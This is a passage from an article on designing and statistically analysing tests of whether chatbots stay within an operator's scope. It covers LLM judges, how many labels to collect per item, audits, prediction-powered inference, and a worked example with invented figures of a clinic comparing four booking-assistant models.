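An evaluator cannot apply the formula to a judge whose validation gives only overall agreement. Choi and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, against one expert on replies from a fictional city government's chatbot. The judge and the expert agreed in 95.7% of cases on whether the chatbot had refused, in 89.7% on whether the reply complied with the policies, and in 95.4% on the final pass or fail. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the two sets of labels are associated, was 0.90. These figures don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

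Agreement on the final verdict is high even though the verdict depends on both of the other judgments, probably because a reply to a prohibited request must both refuse and comply to pass. When the judge and the expert agree that a reply does not refuse, both fail it, even if they disagree about whether it complies. An operator that also accepted compliant replies without a refusal, such as a tactful change of subject, would depend much more on the judgment of compliance, where agreement is lower.

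### Judges of refusal and repeated judging

Glass and Miron found that a prompt that works well with one judge model can work poorly with another. They had people label 450 responses as compliant or noncompliant, a distinction on which two annotators with a codebook nearly always agreed. A single pass by their main judge, LongCat-2.0, matched 83.3% of the human labels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same prompt, matched only 50.7%, because it identified less than 9% of the noncompliant responses. Labelling every response compliant would have matched 46.4% of the human labels.

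Most of the simpler tools did no better at finding noncompliance. A widely used list of refusal phrases caught 4.1% of the noncompliant responses, and most of what it flagged in the whole collection was ordinary answers containing words such as "I cannot". WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, caught 94.1%, but across the collection it flagged seven times as many responses as LongCat flagged in all five of its passes. Not all of these tools were built for Glass and Miron's broad definition of noncompliance.

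Repeating each judgment did not make the labels more accurate here, although it is a common remedy for an unstable judge. The majority label from LongCat's five passes agreed with people on 82.4% of the responses, slightly less than the single pass. Taking a majority can cancel a model's random errors, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of the instructions that recurs in every pass.

The repeated passes did help identify doubtful labels. LongCat matched the human labels on 92% of the 300 responses for which all five passes agreed. The human-labelled sample deliberately over-represented unstable responses, which made up a third of it but only 4% of the whole collection. In a scope test, an evaluator who kept only the stable verdicts would have more accurate labels but would probably lose many of the replies to contested requests.

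## Designing a scope test that allows for disagreement

Suppose a clinic is choosing between four models, W, X, Y and Z, for its booking assistant and can afford a test of 600 requests. All the clinic's figures in this section are invented.

### Writing the narrative

The manager begins with a paragraph that works like a TREC narrative:

"The assistant does what our receptionists do on the phone. It books, moves and cancels appointments, tells patients where to go and what to bring, and passes on the standard preparation instructions. It gives no advice on symptoms, medicines or results."

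The manager then rules on 40 sample requests that the test will not reuse. If a ruling settles a general point, the manager adds that point to the narrative. The clinic puts the finished narrative in the system prompt word for word, so that the models and the assessors work from the same text. The manager can also rule again on ten of the samples a week later, without looking at the earlier answers. If three of the ten rulings change, the clinic has not yet decided its scope, and assessors cannot be expected to guess it.

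### Drawing the requests

The clinic draws 400 requests at random from patients' messages, after removing names and contact details, and has a language model generate the other 200. Sampling real messages at random shows what patients ask and how often their questions are contested. But perhaps only 45 of the 400 are out of scope, so a single extra failure would move the out-of-scope answer rate by two percentage points. The generated requests bring the number of out-of-scope requests to about 240.

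Test designers can make generated requests as hard as they want, as Liu and colleagues found when they varied how the requests in their test were written. The clinic should therefore also publish results for the 400 real messages alone, because only those results can be used to estimate how often the assistant will fail the clinic's patients.

### Collecting scope labels before any model answers

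Three receptionists label all 600 requests, each in a different random order. They see the whole conversation and can answer that the policy doesn't settle whether a request is in scope. They finish labeling before any model replies, because reading a sensible answer to a borderline request may persuade an assessor that the request was in scope.

Each assessor then rechecks the requests whose labels differ, mixed with others so that nobody can tell which are in dispute. Once this has removed slips, the assessors agree that 300 requests are in scope, 200 are out of scope and 40 are partly in scope. They still disagree on 60, which fall into five themes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that each assessor interprets a theme the same way throughout.

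| Theme of the contested requests | Requests | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions about preparation ("does black coffee count?") | 20 | In | Out | In |
| Medicines before an appointment | 12 | Out | Out | In |
| Which clinician to see | 14 | In | Out | Out |
| Whether results are back | 8 | In | In | Out |
| Forms and sick notes | 6 | In | Out | In |

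Fleiss' kappa for these labels is 0.88, which most researchers would consider excellent.

If the manager can decide now whether a theme is in scope, that decision should go into the system prompt before the models answer. In this example the manager is undecided, so the clinic keeps the 60 requests as a separate group.

### More requests or more labels per request

The clinic has bought 1,800 scope labels, three for each of 600 requests, but it could have bought one label for each of 1,800 requests instead. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and one label per item was consistently best.

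Labeling more items helps more than collecting several labels per item. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. Random errors then shrink the measured gap between two models to 60% of its true size. Using the majority of three labels, which is right 89.6% of the time, raises this to 79%, an improvement by a factor of 1.32. Tripling the number of items instead reduces the random variation in the gap by a factor of √3, or 1.73. In an experiment with human ratings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

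Other researchers recommend many more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 labels per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough for every dataset they tried, on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten labels per item.

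The recommendations differ because they serve different aims. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that adding items is generally better if a model is scored against the majority vote, while adding raters is generally better if it is scored against the whole spread of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

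Neither aim quite matches the clinic's. Dorner and Hardt's proof assumes that a label is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, which may not hold for contested requests. Its conclusion can also fail if errors favour the worse model or if new items are expensive. Each new request in a scope test needs a handling contract, four replies and four verdicts, so it costs much more than another label. The spread of opinion matters little to the clinic either, since the manager's ruling stands however many receptionists disagree.

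The clinic needs enough labels to find the questions the manager should rule on. If one qualified assessor in five would read a request differently from the rest, two assessors will reveal the disagreement 32% of the time, three 48% and five 67%. Two assessors are the minimum, and a third is worth paying for. Beyond that, the clinic might have a few extra people label one or two requests of each type, because the manager needs to see a theme only once.

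### Judging the replies

Before the models answer, the clinic writes one handling contract for each uncontested request and two for each contested request, one per reading. With these 660 contracts, the clinic can score the same reply under any assessor's labels.

For "does black coffee count?", the in-scope contract requires the assistant to pass on the standard instructions about drinks. The out-of-scope contract forbids this and requires the assistant to direct the patient to the staff. A reply could meet both contracts if the clinic wrote them loosely, but in this example every reply to a contested request meets exactly one.

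### How large an audit has to be

An automated judge checks the 2,160 replies to the agreed requests and flags 150 as failures. Two receptionists then read all 150, along with 300 of the 2,010 replies the judge passed, without knowing which model wrote each reply or whether the judge had flagged it. They confirm 131 failures among the flagged replies and find one among the 300 others.

Reading every flagged reply eliminates false alarms, which matter most when failures are rare. If a chatbot truly fails 5% of the time, a one-percentage-point mistake in the judge's false-positive rate moves the failure rate corrected for judge error 19 times as far as the same mistake in its sensitivity. An evaluator who cannot read every flagged reply should therefore use most of the audit to check correct replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an adaptive method for dividing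 the audit to narrow the confidence interval.

Missed failures are harder to find. One missed failure in 300 responses suggests that the judge missed about seven in all, but it could have missed about 30. Its sensitivity is therefore probably near 95% but could be as low as 80%.

If an audit measures sensitivity directly, its margin of error depends on how many real failures the audit contains, rather than on its total size:

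margin = 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of failures)

The table applies this to a judge that catches about 70% of failures.

| Real failures in the audit | Margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 13 | 25 percentage points |
| 50 | 13 |
| 115 | 8 |
| 323 | 5 |

The third row matches Liu and colleagues' audit of 200 replies. The clinic's models fail far less often, so a random audit of the same size would contain only about 13 failures.

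The audit in *ScopeBench* shows that a judge's sensitivity can remain uncertain even when a sample of the runs it passed contains no violations. The expert found none in 50 such runs, but that result is compatible with a violation rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, about 50 of the 882 runs that the judge passed would be violations, and the judge's sensitivity would be about 82%.

### Reporting the results

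The first two columns below cover only the agreed requests. A request that is partly in scope counts in both columns, so the rates are out of 340 requests with something permitted and 240 with something prohibited. The scores are the share of all 600 requests that the model handled correctly. Pooling is tolerable here because the test has similar numbers of both kinds of request.

| Model | Withheld something permitted | Gave something prohibited | Contested requests answered | Score by assessor 1 | Score by assessor 2 | Score by assessor 3 | Range in points |
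|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.8% | 5.0% | 77% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 92.3% | 4.7 |
| X | 5.3% | 1.7% | 28% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 2.7 |
| Y | 2.9% | 10.0% | 87% | 92.3% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 5.3 |
| Z | 15.0% | 2.5% | 13% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 |

W ranks first by two assessors' labels, and X ranks first by the third's. A clinic that is more worried about giving medical advice than about annoying patients might still choose X, because X gives out prohibited content a third as often as W.

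To check how stable the ranking of models is, the clinic can adapt Voorhees's method by choosing one assessor's labels for each theme, which gives 243 possible sets of labels.

| Pair | Usual leader | Label sets in which the other model leads |
|---|---|---|
| W and X | W | 73 of 243 (30%) |
| X and Y | X | 66 of 243 (27%) |
| Y and Z | Y | 40 of 243 (16%) |
| W and Y, W and Z, X and Z | W, W, X | 0 |

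Despite a kappa of 0.88, the top two models swap places in almost a third of the sets. Most of these swaps come from the follow-up questions about preparation. X leads in only 5% of the remaining sets if the manager rules those questions in scope, but in 80% if the manager rules them out of scope. The manager's ruling on black coffee therefore largely determines which model scores higher. After the ruling, the clinic should add it to the system prompt and rerun at least those 20 requests, since the models may answer differently.

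The published report should include the narrative, the assessors' qualifications and individual labels, and the agreement on each label separately. It should also name the version of each model and the judge, and give the audit as counts of correct and incorrect verdicts so that readers can make their own corrections.

### Chance in the requests and in the assessors

The swap shares don't account for the fact that the clinic could by chance have drawn different requests. W is right on four more of the agreed requests than X. If W and X never failed on the same request, their results differ on 40 of the agreed requests, so another draw could easily have put X ahead.

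A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing a new set of 600 requests from the original 600, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It scores the models on the new set, and repeats the process thousands of times. To include the assessors, the clinic has to draw them again as well. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe three ways to do this:

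1. If everyone labelled everything, draw requests and assessors separately, and apply the drawn assessors to every drawn request.
2. If different people labelled different requests, draw the requests, then draw labels for each request from the people who labelled it.
3. If fixed groups of people labelled batches, draw batches, then draw requests and people within each batch.

The second method does not account for each rater's habits across items, so it makes results look more certain than they are. On DICES, the set of chatbot conversations rated by 123 people, Pandita and colleagues compared a simulated model with a slightly worse one. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 by the second method and 0.045 by the first. On a set of social media comments labelled in batches, a significant difference in accuracy required 500 labels by the second method and 2,500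 by the third.

The first method fits the clinic's design. W's average lead over X across the three assessors is 1.1 percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.7 points if the clinic redraws only the requests, and about 6.3 points if it also draws one assessor at random each time. Both margins are normal approximations and assume that W answered every contested request that X answered. The choice of assessor therefore adds more uncertainty than the choice of requests. Even the wider margin may be too narrow, because it is based on only three assessors.

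### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a judge's labels without trusting them. The judge labels a large set of replies, and people label a small one that the judge also labels. The evaluator uses the small set to measure the judge's bias and subtracts it:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − people's rate on the small set)

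Suppose the judge flags 8% of 2,000 replies as failures. On another 200 replies, the judge flags 9% and people flag 6%. The corrected failure rate is 8% − (9% − 6%), or 5%. This correction doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, but the 200 replies have to be a random sample of the same kind of replies as the 2,000.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. For n automated labels, m human labels, a true failure rate t and a judge's rate p, it is:

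variance = p(1 − p)/n + [share of replies misjudged − (t − p)²]/m

The human labels alone would give a variance of t(1 − t)/m. So even with unlimited automated labels, the judge helps only if its mistakes are rare compared with the variation in the replies.

For example, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash missed 30.4% of failures and flagged 4.7% of correct replies. If chatbots fail 30% of the time, adding unlimited labels from a judge with these error rates cuts the human labels needed for a given precision by about 42%. If they fail 5% of the time, the evaluator needs about 24% more human labels than without the judge, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the real failures it catches.

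A refinement called power tuning prevents this by giving the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, which approaches 0 if they add nothing. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the tuned method never has less statistical power than the human labels alone when the samples are large, but it can do worse with very few human labels. The paper's software therefore requires at least 15 human labels before it reports statistics from a judge, though 15 is far too few to estimate a rate precisely.

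Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit is likely to apply when an operator tests the strongest available model. In their experiments, the saving was even smaller.

People may also label smaller units than the clinic scores, such as single items in a contract. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem in search, where people judge documents but the score is for a query. The paper tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems.

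For the clinic's 2,160 replies, reading every reply the judge flagged is simpler and more informative than using prediction-powered inference. That method becomes more useful after launch, when there may be too many flagged replies to read.

### Testing whether a model can replace an assessor

The clinic may want a language model to take over from one of its assessors. High agreement with the majority label is weak evidence without another person's score for comparison. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with people directly. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

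1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's after subtracting an allowance from the latter, since people cost more.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

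The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The basic test can approve a useless judge when failures are rare. Suppose three people agree on how to label 200 replies, 12 of which are failures, and a judge labels all 200 as acceptable. The judge does worse than each person on only 6% of the replies, so it would pass the test with an allowance of 10 percentage points. A scope test would need the modification that Calderon and colleagues propose for unbalanced labels.

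*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares the panel's agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. With the clinic's agreement of 0.88, the mixed panel's agreement would have to stay above about 0.87. Because agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a judge that passes everything gains little when failures are rare.

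About 100 items are often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 with each model's best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a good result on another task does not justify replacing the clinic's assessors. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

A pass would mean that the model applies the policy much as the receptionists do. If they all misread it, a model that makes the same mistake will pass, and one that follows the manager's intent more closely may fail. A model can also pass when its labels differ from those of a minority of assessors, who may be the only ones who know how the clinic works. The test therefore works better for adherence labels, where the contract has already settled the scope, than for scope labels.

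### Choosing, meeting a threshold and tracking changes

Only the requests that models handle differently matter for choosing between them. An operator on a tight budget could run the models first, then have assessors label only the requests that some models answered and others declined, without letting the assessors see the replies. This would save most of the labelling if the models behave alike on most requests, but it would not give an absolute failure rate.

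An operator with a fixed threshold needs the out-of-scope answer rate, and disputed labels affect it much more. With the contested requests included, W's rate is 6.7% by the first assessor's labels, 17.5% by the second's and 11.5% by the third's. X's rates are 2.0%, 6.2% and 4.2%. If the clinic's limit is 5%, X passes by the first and third assessors' labels but fails by the second's. The clinic should either have the manager rule on the contested requests or require the model to pass by the strictest reading.

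Low thresholds also require many requests. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives out something prohibited in fewer than 1% of cases, the clinic needs 299 relevant requests with no failures. For a limit of one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops threshold tests that combine an imperfect judge with a small human-labelled set. Some of its experiments create the judge's mistakes by changing true labels at fixed rates, so they do not show how well the tests work when mistakes cluster on borderline replies.

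To track one model over time, the clinic should keep the requests, scope labels and contracts the same and compare each new reply with the old one. Suppose an update corrects 18 replies and spoils six. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The clinic should keep the old replies and have any new judge score them too, because a change of judge could look like a change in the chatbot. It should also draw fresh patient messages every few months and report those results separately, because patients' questions change and developers may tune the assistant to the fixed set.

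### A cheaper test

The clinic's scope labels take 30 hours at one minute each. Writing 660 contracts at three minutes each takes another 33. Having two people each read the 450 replies in the audit and all 240 replies to contested requests, at one minute per reply, adds 23 hours, for a total of 86. *ScopeBench*'s judge cost an average of $0.23 per run. At that price, the clinic's 2,640 verdicts would cost about $600, and probably less, because chatbot replies are shorter than the agent runs in *ScopeBench*.

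A smaller test could use 150 real messages. Two assessors would label them, and one person would read all 600 replies. The test would need no automated judge or written contracts and would take about 15 hours. If a tenth of the messages were contested, the manager could rule on them in an hour.

The smaller test is enough for many operators. It would measure W's 7.2-point lead over Z on the agreed requests with a margin of about 6 points, so the clinic could probably reject Z. The clinic would also find any model that readily interprets test results, but it could not distinguish W from X or verify a low failure rate.

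It makes sense to start with the smaller test and extend it only if the best models have similar scores or a failure would do serious harm. For the clinic, deciding whether the 20 follow-up questions about preparation are in scope would help more to distinguish W from X than testing another 600 requests.
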